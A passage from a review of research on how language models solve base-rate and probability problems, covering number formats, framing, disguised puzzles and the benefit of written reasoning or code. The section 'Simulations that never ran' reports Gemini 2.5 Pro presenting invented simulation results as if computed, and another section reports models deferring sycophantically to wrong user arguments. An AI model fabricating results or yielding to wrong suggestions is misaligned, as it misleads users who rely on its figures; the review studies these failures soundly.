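| Added instruction | Gemini 2.0 Flash | o3-mini | DeepSeek R1 |
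|---|---|---|---|
| None | Right in one run and wrong in another, with faulty reasoning in both | Wrong: believed the cat | Right, by Bayes' rule |
| Use Gigerenzer's natural frequencies | Right, but turned only the 90% into cases | Right: 180 of 270 | Right book, wrong probability (50%) |
| Represent the cases as plastic blocks and count them | Right, but counted the 18 and left out the 9 | Right: 18 of 27 | Right: 18 of 27 |
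| Colour the blocks and explain to a 12-year-old | Right, with the same omission | Right, after confusing two groups of blocks | Right: 18 of 27, with the wrong colours |

None of the models used counts without a hint, and they did so unevenly when told to. In response to the second prompt, DeepSeek R1 switched between cases, percentages and decimals for 7,344 words and ended with a wrong probability, although it had applied Bayes' rule correctly without any hint. o3-mini solved the same version twice, first with percentages and then with 1,000 imagined cases.

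Araya calls this a bias towards symbolic reasoning and a "phobia" of natural frequencies, and suggests that it comes from training on edited expert writing, which leaves out the rough, intuitive stages of solving a problem. Many of Weber's students also preferred probabilities, and few of those students found the answer. A model that can apply Bayes' rule reliably, however, is using a different correct method. The choice of method still matters to a teacher who wants an explanation for children, which is Araya's main concern.

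One puzzle and 13 runs are too few to show that the instruction to count helped, even though all nine runs with a hint chose the right book, compared with two of the four without one. Gemini 2.0 Flash gave opposite answers to the identical prompt, so chance alone can produce a difference this large. The question also had a yes-or-no answer, which a model could get right by ignoring the cat and going by the 90%. Gemini did more or less that in its successful run without a hint. Only five of the nine runs with a hint gave the correct probability.

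The hint also indicated the type of problem, since anyone who knows the literature would associate "natural frequencies" and Gigerenzer's name with Bayesian problems. Without the hint, the model had to recognise the problem from the positions of a barn, a cow, a duck and other objects in a picture, given as coordinates from which it had to calculate distances. An improvement might therefore come from recognising the type of problem rather than from counting. A control prompt that said "use Bayes' rule" would help to separate the two explanations. The study did not test the effect of natural frequencies in the problem itself, because the input never changed from percentages to counts.

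### Other ways of writing the same number

Whether counts and percentages produce different answers is part of a more general question about whether a model gives the same answer when a quantity is written in another form. Atta-Duncan (2026), in *Same Quantity, Different Answer*, tested this with 3,600 short word problems about lengths, volumes and speeds. None involves a base rate, but they measure sensitivity to form much more precisely than a handful of Bayesian puzzles could. A program generated each problem with an exact answer, then rewrote it in one or more equivalent forms: 0.5 as 1/2, 0.25 as 25%, 12 as "twelve", 8,230 as 8.23 × 10³, or 2 metres as 200 centimetres. Each kind of rewriting covered 1,000 problems.

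The test covered five open-weight systems, two of which were the same model, Qwen3.5-9B, at different levels of compression. GPT-OSS-20B ran with low reasoning effort. The others ran with their reasoning mode off, though they could still write steps in their answers. The table shows how many percentage points each system lost when a problem changed from its standard form. A minus sign marks a gain.

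| System | Correct in standard form | Loss with fractions | Loss with percentages | Loss with converted units | Correct in every form |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 99.3% | 7.2 | −0.4 | −0.3 | 96.3% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, 4-bit | 99.5% | 6.1 | 1.4 | −0.4 | 94.2% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, 8-bit | 99.5% | 8.0 | 0.4 | −0.2 | 93.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 99.6% | −0.2 | 0.6 | 2.6 | 98.1% |
| Mistral Small 4 | 96.9% | 9.3 | 0.2 | 28.1 | 84.8% |

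Accuracy on a single form of a problem overstates how reliable a system is. Mistral Small 4 answered 97% of the standard problems correctly, but it solved only 85% of them in every form. When answers to the same problem differed between forms, at least one was nearly always correct. At most 0.3% of problems received the same wrong answer in every form.

The change from decimals to percentages made almost no difference, while fractions lowered the scores of four of the five systems by 6 to 9 points. Counts such as "8 of 10" look similar to fractions such as "3/4", but they may affect a model differently. A fraction in these problems usually adds work, because the model has to convert it or carry it through the sum, whereas natural frequencies reduce the work. Response lengths fit this explanation, since Mistral Small 4's typical answer grew from 12 tokens to 109 when the problem contained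 fractions. The results are consistent with the view that a format matters because of the arithmetic it requires, but Atta-Duncan did not vary the amount of calculation separately from the form, so this remains an interpretation.

Mistral Small 4 made a different kind of error with units. Asked for the total length in metres of 11 boards of 330 centimetres each, it multiplied correctly to get 3,630 centimetres and then gave the answer as 3,630 metres. Of its 301 wrong answers on converted units, 265 were off by an exact power of ten, and nearly all of these came from two of the four problem types. Its answers were typically only 11 tokens long, which leaves little room for a conversion step. Here too, the errors appeared where the new form added a step.

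The marking program caused some apparent errors. The prompt asked for a number and a unit without specifying how to write the number, and the program could read 1.494e4 but not 1.494 × 10⁴. It marked GPT-OSS-20B correct on 1.7% of the problems in scientific notation and Mistral Small 4 on 0.5%. After Atta-Duncan corrected for this, the scores were 98.8% and 99.6%. The two versions of Qwen3.5-9B still scored lower, at about 90%, mainly because some answers reached the length limit before finishing.

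A comparison of percentages with counts could easily have the same problem. A model given counts may answer "90 out of 1,080", and a program that recognises only "8.33%" would mark that wrong, so counts would appear to make models worse. Jhang's experiment avoided this by requiring a percentage on the last line in both formats.

A change in a model's answer between forms might still be a useful warning. If a model answers 8% when a problem is in percentages and 60% when it is in counts, the user can tell that at least one answer is wrong without knowing the right one. Atta-Duncan tested this on 120 of the word problems by asking each system three times, either with the numbers in three different forms or with three different wordings and the same numbers. An answer counted only if at least two of the three responses agreed on it, and any disagreement was treated as a warning.

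Changing the form produced 122 warnings in 1,200 decisions, and 121 of them were false alarms, because the majority answer was correct. Changing the wording produced only 15 warnings. Agreement across forms was no better than agreement across wordings at telling reliable answers from unreliable ones. This comparison also has a ceiling effect, because the majority answers contained almost no errors, so it does not show how the two methods would compare on problems that models often get wrong. The false alarms do show that a model's answer can change with the form of a number even when its usual answer is right. A user who treated every such change as a sign of error would have thrown out about one good answer in ten.

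## Does the story around the numbers matter?

Ecological framing can mean giving a problem a familiar setting, using the familiar wording of a famous puzzle, or stressing what someone stands to gain or lose. Changing the setting makes almost no difference to current language models on standard base-rate problems. Stressing gains or losses shifts many of their choices when calculation can't settle the question. Rewording a famous puzzle to disguise it lowers their accuracy, although the new wording may also make the puzzle harder.

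### Familiar settings

People do worse on base-rate problems when the story is familiar than when it is abstract. Pighin, Filimon and Tentori (2024), in *The impact of problem domain on Bayesian inferences*, tested 2,238 UK residents on problems with different stories but matching numbers, always written as natural frequencies. The medical problems were about conditions such as Down's syndrome, the daily-life problems were about things such as organic apples, and the abstract problems were about flying creatures on an imaginary planet. In the last of three studies, 24.7% of people solved the abstract problems, compared with 9.2% for the medical ones and 8.9% for the daily-life ones. The two earlier studies found a smaller gap between abstract and medical problems, about 21% against 12%. Pighin and colleagues suspect that background knowledge interferes with the calculation, but they did not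 test this directly. The most common error they could classify was giving the base rate as the answer, which is the opposite of base-rate neglect.

The effect of a story may also depend on the format of the numbers. Hafenbrädl and Hoffrage sorted their 19 problems by features of the story, such as whether the stakes were high and whether the hypothesis departed from the norm (an incorrect tax return, for example). Most of these features were associated with differences in people's answers, usually more strongly with percentages than with natural frequencies. The problems also differed in their numbers, so this analysis is only exploratory.

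The best evidence on whether the story matters for current models comes from Jhang's 20 new scenarios, on which even Qwen3-8B was almost exactly right. Even if its total error over the 120 percentage problems had come from a single problem, that answer would have been off by less than 3 percentage points, so no scenario can have been much harder than the rest. But every scenario stated all the numbers and what they meant, so the result shows only that models can handle a new story when the problem is laid out like a textbook exercise.

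### Gains and losses

A treatment with an 80% chance of success has a 20% chance of failure, but people often react differently to the two descriptions. In the best-known demonstration, published by Tversky and Kahneman in 1981, a disease threatens 600 people. One programme saves 200 of them for certain. The other has a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and otherwise saves nobody. People tend to choose the certain option when the text describes lives saved, and the gamble when it describes the certain option as 400 deaths. Both programmes save 200 people on average, so neither is better by that measure, but it is inconsistent to switch between them when only the wording changes.

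Models that answer immediately show the same pattern, often very strongly. In November 2026, Chandramouli and Gernand gave six models four scenarios of this kind, each in both gain and loss wording (*Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, 2026). GPT-4.1, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash with its thinking step off, Qwen3 235B and Llama 4 Maverick each answered with a single letter. Loss wording lowered the share of safe choices by between 27 percentage points (Gemini) and 79 (Llama). GPT-4.1 chose the safe option every time under gain wording and 38% of the time under loss wording.

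Before choosing, the models could also read up to four of seven cards with more information about the options. The gap then shrank in most cases, to 4 points for GPT-4.1 with four cards, but for GPT-4o-mini it grew from 60 points without cards to 66 with four. Most of the cards gave reasons against the gamble, so a smaller gap may reflect a push towards the safe option rather than less sensitivity to wording. Among 198 students tested for comparison, the gap was 19 points for decisions made after opening at most one card. But the students always saw the gain scenarios first, and the loss scenarios covered different topics, so wording may not explain the whole gap.

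Advice is less likely to reverse completely. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, wrote 240 scenarios about health, money, careers and legal rights. Each appeared with four chances of success (20%, 40%, 60% and 80%) and in gain, loss and neutral wording, which made 2,880 prompts. Seven models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, had to recommend "yes", "no" or "uncertain" and explain briefly. The recommendation differed between gain and loss wording in 32.4% of cases but flipped between yes and no in only 0.63%. The most common change was from "uncertain" under gain wording to "no" under loss wording. Recommendations changed most often for GPT-4o-mini (63%) and least often for Qwen3-VL-235B (22%), which wrote out long reasoning.

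Random variation does not explain these changes. In a follow-up with three of the models and more conversational prompts, repeated answers to the same prompt disagreed 7% of the time, while answers to the gain and loss versions disagreed 34% of the time. Stating both probabilities in every prompt cut disagreement between the two versions to 6.7%, while telling the model to work out both probabilities itself cut it only to 22.8%. Stating both probabilities also makes the two prompts much more alike, which accounts for part of the larger drop. Zhang and colleagues point out that advice can be consistent and still be bad.

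A third experiment found that models trained to reason resist the effect. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) gave 20 models and 360 people in the United States choices between pairs of gambles, based on three underlying pairs. The choices of leading reasoning models, such as GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1, had correlations of 0.86 to 1 with those of an imaginary agent that always takes the higher average payoff. For conversational models such as GPT-4.1, the correlations were below 0.5. Switching between gains and losses hardly affected the reasoning models but strongly affected the conversational ones. Comparisons within families of open models suggested that training in mathematical reasoning was the main cause of the difference. Ge and colleagues scored a model as consistent if it chose an option under gains as often as it rejected that option under losses. That standard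 is sensible when a payoff turns into an equal loss, but such a change differs in two ways from describing one fixed outcome as a gain or a loss.

The last two experiments both tested Gemini 2.5 Pro. Ge and colleagues group it with the reasoning models, whose choices barely depended on gain or loss wording, but in the experiment by Zhang and colleagues its recommendation changed in 33% of cases. A likely reason is that a model can calculate a gamble's expected payoff, whereas no calculation determines whether someone should accept a treatment with a 40% chance of success.

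Resemblance to a well-known puzzle may also explain part of the effect. In Chandramouli and Gernand's experiment, most of the gap remaining for GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o after they read cards came from one scenario, a disease outbreak in which 400 people "will die for certain". GPT-4.1 chose the safe option in 73% of those runs and GPT-4o in 66%, compared with at least 96.7% in every other scenario. The scenario closely resembles Tversky and Kahneman's problem, so the models may have repeated a pattern from their training text. They may also have reacted to the mention of deaths, and the experiment could not separate these two explanations.

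### Famous puzzles in disguise

*How Reliable Are LLMs When It Comes to Playing Dice?* (Avena, Bet and Busoni, June 2026) is the most extensive recent test of disguised probability puzzles. It used 50 standard exercises from an Italian university textbook and 20 counterintuitive problems, which the researchers adapted from known puzzles or wrote themselves. They tested one model from each of eight developers (ChatGPT 5.4, DeepSeek V3.2, Gemini 3.1, GLM 5, Grok 4, Kimi 2.5, Mistral Large 3 and Qwen 3.5), with chain of thought at medium effort and without it. Each of these 16 configurations attempted every problem four times.

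Average accuracy was 0.96 on the textbook exercises and 0.59 on the counterintuitive problems. Nine configurations scored above 0.99 on the textbook set, while the best score on the counterintuitive set was 0.84, by ChatGPT 5.4 with chain of thought. Chain of thought made a modest difference on the textbook exercises and a large one on the counterintuitive problems, with Mistral Large 3 as the one notable exception. The counterintuitive set has 20 problems, each worth 5 percentage points, so the best configuration solved the equivalent of about 17 and the average one about 12. Repeating each problem four times reduces the effect of chance on a model's score, but it does not make the set of problems more representative.

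To test whether recognizing a puzzle helped the models, Avena and colleagues gave them classic puzzles both in their original form and rewritten as different stories with the same logic. The Linda problem, for example, became a question about four dogs: is the fourth dog more likely to be bad, or to be bad but well groomed? The models solved nearly all the originals, except for Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within every group can reverse when the groups are combined. On the rewritten versions, their accuracy was over 20% lower on average, and configurations without chain of thought did worst.

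Avena and colleagues caution that the figure is only a relative indicator. Some stronger models named the original puzzle despite the disguise, so the comparison may understate how much recognition helps. The researchers also left out one pair, based on a puzzle about two envelopes of money, because the new version required more work than the original, which left fewer than 20 pairs.

*Counterintuitive problems in discrete probability* (Avena, Bet and Busoni, 2026) contains all 20 disguised problems with solutions. At least one is an ordinary base-rate problem, with the same calculation as the mammography problem. In it, a basket holds 54 red apples and 6 green ones, and a blindfolded man can tell the colours apart by touch with 85% accuracy. He picks an apple at random and says it is green. Out of 600 such picks, 60 apples are green and he calls 51 of them green, along with 81 of the 540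 red ones. The chance that the apple is green is therefore 51 ÷ 132, or about 39%.

### A Monty Hall problem with the answer reversed

One disguised puzzle is based on the Monty Hall problem, but the answer remembered from the original is wrong. In the original, a game-show contestant picks one of three doors, with a car behind one and goats behind the other two. The host, who knows where the car is, opens another door to reveal a goat, and the contestant may then switch to the remaining door. As *Why Humans Fail in Solving the Monty Hall Dilemma* explains, switching wins the car two times in three. In six typical games, the contestant first picks the car twice and a goat four times. The host can always show a goat, so all six games continue, and switching wins the four in which the contestant first picked a goat.

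In the version by Avena and colleagues, two doors hide sheep and one hides a car, but the contestant wants one particular "golden" sheep that belongs to a billionaire. The host does not know that this sheep is special. He opens a door that the contestant did not choose and that hides a sheep, picking at random if both remaining doors do. The contestant sees that the sheep behind it is the ordinary one. Whether the contestant should switch can be worked out from six games, two for each possible first choice.

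| First choice | Games | Host shows the ordinary sheep | Host shows the golden sheep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Golden sheep | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Car | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Ordinary sheep | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The story matches only the three games in which the host shows the ordinary sheep. The contestant first picked the golden sheep in two of them and the car in the other, so staying wins the golden sheep two times in three.

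The usual advice to switch works because the host never reveals the prize. Here he can reveal it without knowing, but in this story he doesn't, which rules out three of the four games that began with a wrong choice. Those are the games that make switching worthwhile in the original. The odds form of Bayes' rule gives the same result. Once the ordinary sheep has appeared, the contestant's door hides either the golden sheep or the car, which were equally likely at the start. The host was certain to show the ordinary sheep if the contestant's door hid the golden one, but had only a 50% chance of doing so if it hid the car. The likelihood ratio is therefore 2 in favour of staying. In the original puzzle, it is 2 in favour of switching.

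Several models nevertheless answered "switch". This is better evidence of recognition than a general fall in accuracy would be, because it is the specific error that a remembered solution would produce. A correct answer is weaker evidence of reasoning, since anyone who prefers to stay gets the golden-sheep problem right, even without understanding it. People often do prefer to stay. *Tversky and Kahneman's Cognitive Illusions* reports that most people think switching makes no difference in the original puzzle. *Reasoning and choice in the Monty Hall Dilemma (MHD)* describes an experiment in which people switched less than half the time, even after watching a virtual player win 90% of games by switching.

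### Wrong suggestions

The text around a problem can also contain someone else's answer. Avena and colleagues followed each counterintuitive problem with a note in which the user proposed a wrong answer, and compared accuracy with the earlier results. The table shows relative falls, so 50% would mean that accuracy halved.

| Suggestion in the prompt | Average fall in accuracy |
|---|---|
| A wrong answer that reflects a common human bias | 11% |
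| The same answer with a faulty justification that the researchers wrote | 7% |
| A wrong answer and justification from one of the tested models | 34% |

A 34% fall from the average score of 0.59 would leave about 0.39, or four fewer problems solved out of 20. The difference between 11% and 7% is only about half a problem, so it does not show that a written justification makes a wrong answer less harmful. Every configuration lost accuracy, and chain of thought gave no clear protection. Gemini 3 Flash held up best. DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen 3.5 Plus were among the better performers without suggestions, but lost a lot of accuracy when they saw another model's mistaken argument.

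Avena and colleagues describe this as sycophancy, the tendency of a model to agree with the user. They suggest that models find other models' arguments persuasive because these resemble correct answers in style and structure. The selection of arguments may also have contributed, since each mistaken argument came from the best-performing model that had got the problem wrong, so a strong model had already made the same error. A model might also treat the suggestion as evidence and fail to find the mistake, rather than defer to the user. Presenting the same argument as an anonymous student's work would help to separate deference from this alternative.

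### Does failure under disguise show a lack of reasoning?

Avena and colleagues conclude that current models "are not yet genuine probabilistic reasoners", much as Jiang and colleagues had concluded about earlier models. They argue that a system that reasons from a problem's structure should do equally well whatever the story, and the models did not. The argument holds only if the disguise changes nothing except the story.

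Many of the 20 problems are hard for other reasons. In one, buses arrive every 10 minutes on average, a strike stops them on 1% of days, and someone has waited an hour without seeing a bus. Out of 100,000 mornings, 1,000 would have a strike, and on about 245 of the others no bus would come for an hour by chance, so the probability of a strike is about 80%. But the question asks how much longer the person should expect to wait. The official answer, 696 minutes, assumes that buses run all night and that a strike can end only at midnight. A model could therefore handle the base rate correctly and still get the final answer wrong.

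The answers to other problems depend on how the solver reads them. A thief takes two plants at random from 51 petunias and 50 orchids, and Bob sees that one of the two is a petunia. If he happened to see one of the plants at random, the probability that both are petunias is 50%, which is the official answer. If he knows only that at least one is a petunia, the probability is one in three. For a problem about two guards, Avena and colleagues accepted two different answers. So misleading intuitions, longer calculations and ambiguous wording all contribute to the gap between 0.96 and 0.59. The comparison of originals with disguised versions is fairer, but it can have the same problem, as the excluded envelope puzzle shows.

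A better test would use altered puzzles that are easier than the originals. *The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) did this with 30 riddles. In one of them, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday, because Sunday is the name of his horse. In the altered version he rides out on Monday, so there is no trick. Nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, gave an answer and a one-sentence explanation without a thinking mode. They answered 84.9% of the real riddles correctly but only 50.7% of the altered ones. A group of 100 people answered 50.5% of the real riddles and 80.5% of the altered ones correctly. People found the altered riddles easier, so added difficulty probably doesn't explain the models' errors.

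Fascendini and colleagues also tested whether the models had memorized the riddles, by giving them the first 40% of each text and asking for the rest. The more closely a model could recite a riddle, the more likely it was to solve that riddle and the less likely it was to solve the altered version, as we would expect if the models relied on recognition. Asking "How is this possible?" about an ordinary event suggests a trick, so it is reasonable to look for one, but people saw the same question and mostly gave the plain answer. The results are limited evidence about models that think at length before answering, and even without a thinking mode, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the plain answer to most of the altered riddles.

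Changes in wording affect people as well as models, so sensitivity to wording does not by itself distinguish the two. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (Studdiford and Lupyan, 2026) compared 142 people with 46 models on short questions about everyday events. Both groups did well when asked whether soup on a stove gets warmer when someone turns the stove on, but made many more errors when one word was changed so that the soup was on a table. Across all the questions, people answered 71% correctly, while DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before answering, reached 90% and GPT-5.2 reached 87%. People in a second group tended to repeat their errors when they saw the same questions again. If such errors proved that models do not reason, they would prove the same of people. This also applies to the base-rate problems that Pighin and colleagues used, where changing the story more than doubled people's success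 rate.

The evidence supports the narrower claim that models sometimes apply a remembered solution to a problem it does not fit, especially when they answer without much reasoning. Avena and colleagues come close to this when they conclude that the models have mathematical ability but that it is not yet fully stable.

Recognition of known problems fits the puzzle results best of the four explanations for the models' errors. It explains the "switch" answers and the errors on altered riddles, while a preference for counts or a shortage of computing steps would explain neither. The models must often recognise a method and not just a stored answer, because otherwise they could not have solved Jhang's new scenarios. The number of steps still matters, since chain of thought helped most on the counterintuitive problems. The effects of gain and loss wording are harder to attribute to recognition,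 because they appeared across hundreds of newly written scenarios. They are closer to the resemblance view, in which a striking feature of the description guides the answer when nothing prompts a calculation. This support is indirect, because none of the experiments on gains and losses required a model to combine a base rate with new evidence.

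## Does working the calculation out remove the error?

When a problem states all the necessary numbers, working through the calculation removes most of the error. Current models that write out their steps get nearly exact answers on problems that a formula can solve, and with a code tool they can do the same on problems that need simulation. Immediate answers are much less reliable. Most of the evidence comes from problems that used percentages or other probabilities throughout, so a switch to counts cannot explain the improvement.

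### Networks of linked probabilities

The effect was already large in an earlier generation of models. Nafar, Venable and Kordjamshidi (2024), in *Reasoning over Uncertain Text by Generative Large Language Models*, tested three models that did not write long chains of thought by default (the June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and Llama 3 70B) on 900 problems about events that are either true or false. Each problem has two to ten events, and the probability of every event except the first depends on one other event. A diagram of such dependencies is called a Bayesian network.

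In one example, event G has a 40% probability of being true. Event P has a 22% probability of being true if G is true and 87% if G is false, and the task is to find the overall probability of P. Out of 100 cases, G is true in 40, and P is true in 8.8 of those. G is false in the other 60, and P is true in 52.2 of those. P is therefore true in 61 of the 100 cases. The same numbers also make a base-rate problem, which is to find the probability that G is true if P is true. The answer is 8.8 ÷ 61, or about 14%.

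Each additional event adds four percentages to the text, so a problem with ten events contains 38. Those ten events have 1,024 possible combinations of true and false, and the solver needs a manageable way to add up the probabilities of the relevant ones.

Nafar and colleagues compared five ways for a model to answer: giving a number directly, writing a chain of thought, writing Python code for the arithmetic, writing Python code for a simulation, and translating the problem into ProbLog, a language in which the programmer specifies the probabilities and a solver computes the answer. They counted an answer as correct if it was within one percentage point of the true value. The table shows GPT-4's accuracy with each method.

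| Method | Two events | Five events | Ten events | All 900 problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 44% | 9% | 2% | 14% |
| Chain of thought | 78% | 25% | 7% | 29% |
| Python arithmetic | 100% | 58% | 7% | 48% |
| Python simulation | 100% | 100% | 88% | 94% |
| ProbLog | 99% | 100% | 96% | 98% |

The prompts for every method except the direct answer included three worked examples. When the researchers added examples that gave only final answers to the direct prompt, accuracy fell to 1% for all three models, no better than random guessing.

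GPT-4's main difficulty was working out which numbers to multiply and add, and in what order. It could read the problems, since in separate tests it listed every probability and identified every dependency correctly, even with ten events. When Python did the arithmetic exactly, accuracy with ten events was still only 7%, the same as with written steps, so arithmetic errors were not the main cause.

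A simulation avoids most of that task. The program generates many imaginary cases, first setting G to true or false at random, then setting P with the probability that applies for that value of G, and so on. It then counts how often the event in question occurs. The model only has to write down how each event depends on another, which the text states. Someone who solves a problem with natural frequencies also counts imagined cases, so this kind of code combines calculation with counting.

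Nafar and colleagues also tested models on 100 problems adapted from a collection of causal puzzles, with more natural wording and at most four events. GPT-4 solved 20% of them directly, about 65% with a chain of thought, and 96% to 98% with code. The researchers concluded that difficulty depends on the number of events and the depth of reasoning, not on how natural the language is. They did not test the same problems in both kinds of wording, so their conclusion about language is weaker than the one about depth.

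### Revising probabilities as evidence arrives

The 2023 accuracy figures are out of date, but newer models still do much worse when they answer immediately. In *From Prompts to Posteriors* (October 2026), Filbry, Melo and Gal used tasks in which evidence arrives in stages and the model has to revise its probabilities each time.

In one of the tasks, ProteinWorld, the model has to identify an invented protein. The prompt lists the possible proteins, their starting probabilities, how their properties vary, and what each experiment measures. The model chooses an experiment, sees the result, and gives a new probability for every protein. A program generates new numbers for each world, so no model can have memorised the answers.

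In a small example, four proteins start out equally probable, and an experiment measures the helix-torsion index at −1.47. This result is about 29 times as likely for Xylocorein as for Nebulase, and it practically rules out the other two proteins. Xylocorein is therefore 96.7% probable. Without reasoning, Google's open-weight model Gemma 4 31B gave Xylocorein 64.3% and Nebulase 35.7%, which are odds of less than 2 to 1 instead of 29 to 1. It ranked the proteins correctly but gave the evidence far too little weight. This error is not base-rate neglect, because all four proteins had the same base rate. With reasoning switched on, the model answered 96.7%.

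Filbry and colleagues compared each model with an exact Bayesian reference. The reference starts from the same probabilities as the model and sees the same results. After each one, it multiplies every protein's probability by the likelihood of that result for that protein, then rescales the products so that they add up to 1. The distance between the reference and the model is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

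divergence = sum over all hypotheses of p × log(p ÷ q)

Here p is the probability the reference gives a hypothesis and q is the probability the model gives it. The divergence is zero when the two agree, and it is about 0.32 for Gemma's answer without reasoning. It grows fastest when a model almost rules out a hypothesis that the evidence still supports. Filbry and colleagues chose the measure for this property because they consider it worse for a scientist to discard a viable hypothesis too early than to keep a refuted one too long.

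The full test used five worlds, each with eight proteins and six experiments. Each protein was the right answer once, which made 40 runs per model. The other task was 20 Questions, with 40 target animals. The model asks yes-or-no questions and keeps a changing shortlist of animals with a probability for each. Nobody can state the exact probability that a given animal fits a given answer, so the reference uses the model's own judgments. The game therefore tests whether a model's overall probabilities follow from its separate judgments, not whether those judgments are right.

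Five open-weight models (Qwen2.5-32B, Phi-4, Gemma 4 31B, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen3.6-35B) were tested without reasoning. They could write only the probabilities, so these were direct answers in the strict sense. In both tasks, all five diverged substantially from the reference after a few pieces of evidence. On average, their final probability for the right answer was over 30 percentage points lower than that of a program that applied Bayes' rule and chose its own experiments. In ProteinWorld, the newer models often picked out the most probable protein but gave it too much or too little probability, while the weaker ones did little better than chance.

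Switching on reasoning in ProteinWorld brought the divergence of the two Gemma 4 models and Qwen3.6-35B close to zero, however many experiments they had seen. Gemma 4 31B identified the proteins as well as the Bayesian program did. The remaining errors were arithmetic slips and answers that reached the length limit before the last step. The models also spent thousands of tokens rechecking answers that were already correct.

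Reasoning also helped all three models in 20 Questions, but even Gemma 4 31B stayed mostly consistent for only the first ten or so questions. Part of the difference may be that ProteinWorld provides every number the calculation needs, while the model must supply them itself in 20 Questions.

Training can also improve immediate answers. In *Using Probabilistic Programs to Train Inductive Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Jagadish and colleagues (2026) used programs to compute posterior probabilities for more than 10,000 invented scenarios, then trained two small models on those probabilities. The training brought the models' estimates for new scenarios closer to the programs' results.

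### Simulations that never ran

Written reasoning is limited when no formula gives the answer. In the hard version of ProteinWorld, a protein's properties depend on one another in complicated ways, and the experiments measure them with noise. The likelihood of a result is then an average over too many combinations of properties to list. The practical way to find it is a Monte Carlo simulation, which draws many random examples of each protein and averages how well they fit the result.

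Filbry and colleagues tested this version on Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model from 2025. With reasoning but no code tool, the model set up the calculation correctly, recognised that the problem had no exact solution, and named Monte Carlo simulation as the right method. It then reported made-up results as if it had run a simulation. The table shows one example with four proteins, which again had equal starting probabilities.

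| Protein | Bayesian reference | Reasoning only | Reasoning, with simulation forbidden | Reasoning and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronocortin | 36.0% | 10.2% | 54.6% | 37.2% |
| Glycorectin | 21.6% | 0.8% | 45.4% | 21.4% |
| Luminase | 16.2% | 4.3% | 0% | 14.8% |
| Somatoplexin | 26.1% | 84.7% | 0% | 26.6% |

In the made-up simulation, the model assigned a probability of 85% to a protein whose true probability was 26%. A reader could not tell from the final numbers that the model had not calculated them.

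Forbidding simulation in the prompt stopped the invention but did not fix the answer. The model now based its answer on the average properties of each protein and assigned zero probability to two proteins whose combined probability should have been 42%. The divergence rose from about 1.1 to 4.9 when each zero is counted as one in a million, as Filbry and colleagues do. Under Bayes' rule, later evidence also cannot raise a zero, because multiplying it by any likelihood still gives zero.

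With a code tool, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a correct program, drew a million examples of each protein, and came within about one percentage point of the reference for every protein. The remaining differences were no larger than random sampling would produce. Across all runs, using code brought the divergence close to zero, and the model identified proteins as well as the Bayesian program did.

Only one model, now more than a year old, received the code tool. Not every model invented results. Gemma 4 31B identified that it could not run code and went straight to a rough numerical approximation. Filbry and colleagues did not test code without reasoning, so the experiment does not show whether code would be enough without the written analysis that came before it.

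### Prose problems with reasoning switched off

The models in Jhang's main experiment were almost perfect on base-rate problems when the numbers were neatly laid out. In follow-up tests in November 2026, Jhang put the numbers into prose and switched off thinking mode for most models. Jhang first ran a pilot on GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3-8B, with only four to six problems in each condition. A larger exploratory test followed, in which Jhang gave five models eight base-rate problems in every combination of four ways of answering and five answer scales.

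Each figure in the next table is a model's average error, in percentage points, across all five scales. Each average covers 40 answers, except one that covers 37 because three answers were incomplete. The "prior, shift, final" prompt asked the model to write a starting probability, then how far the evidence moves it, then a final estimate. It also told the model not to copy a percentage from the text.

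| Model | One estimate | Prior, shift, final | Five weighted estimates | One estimate, then five weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, low reasoning effort | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.16 | 0.49 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 11.1 | 15.4 | 13.2 | 9.9 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 15.7 | 25.4 | 21.1 | 19.3 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super 120B | 24.1 | 16.7 | 24.8 | 25.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 26.3 | 27.5 | 23.3 | 25.7 |

The one model that reasoned before answering made almost no errors, while the other four were off by 11 to 26 points when they gave a single estimate. The models differ in other ways, so this contrast alone does not show that reasoning reduced the errors. But Filbry and colleagues found a similar contrast when they switched reasoning on and off in the same models.

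In the pilot, the short scaffold cut GPT-4o-mini's error from 10.9 points to 6.4 on four problems. In the larger test, it clearly helped only Nemotron and made three other models worse, including GPT-4o-mini.

One likely reason for the mixed results is that the scaffold does not include the calculation. It requires the model to state how far the evidence should move the probability, which is the hardest number to find and depends on the starting probability. For example, one of the tests in Jhang's main experiment raises a probability of 1% by about 7 percentage points but raises a probability of 10% by 40. If a model fills in the "shift" line without working out how many people test positive, its answer is still a guess.

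Asking for the arithmetic itself worked much better. Jhang planned this comparison in advance and ran it on 12 base-rate scenarios with Qwen3-8B, Gemma 4 26B, Nemotron and Spark X2.6, all with thinking off. The models' average error was 5.05 percentage points when they were told to give one number and 0.76 when they were told to break the problem into arithmetic steps first.

The improvement over a strictly direct answer may have been even larger. When asked for one number, Qwen3-8B and Nemotron used only 11 or 12 tokens on average, but Gemma used 110, so it must often have written something before its answer. If some of that text was calculation, the 5.05 includes answers that Gemma worked out first.

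### More estimates are not more calculation

Asking a model for several estimates also makes it write more, but did not have the same benefit. In the planned comparison, the average error on the base-rate scenarios rose from 5.05 points with one estimate to 7.75 with several, and to 10.51 when the model also had to weight each estimate.

Asking for several estimates comes from research on people, who can sometimes improve a guess by making a second one and averaging the two. Averaging removes errors that differ from one estimate to the next, but it leaves any error that all the estimates share. If a model overlooks the false-alarm rate in all five estimates, their average will have the same flaw. Jhang also points out that the estimates come from a single response, so they are not independent. When a problem has one exact answer and the model has already found it, any different estimate it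 adds will be wrong.

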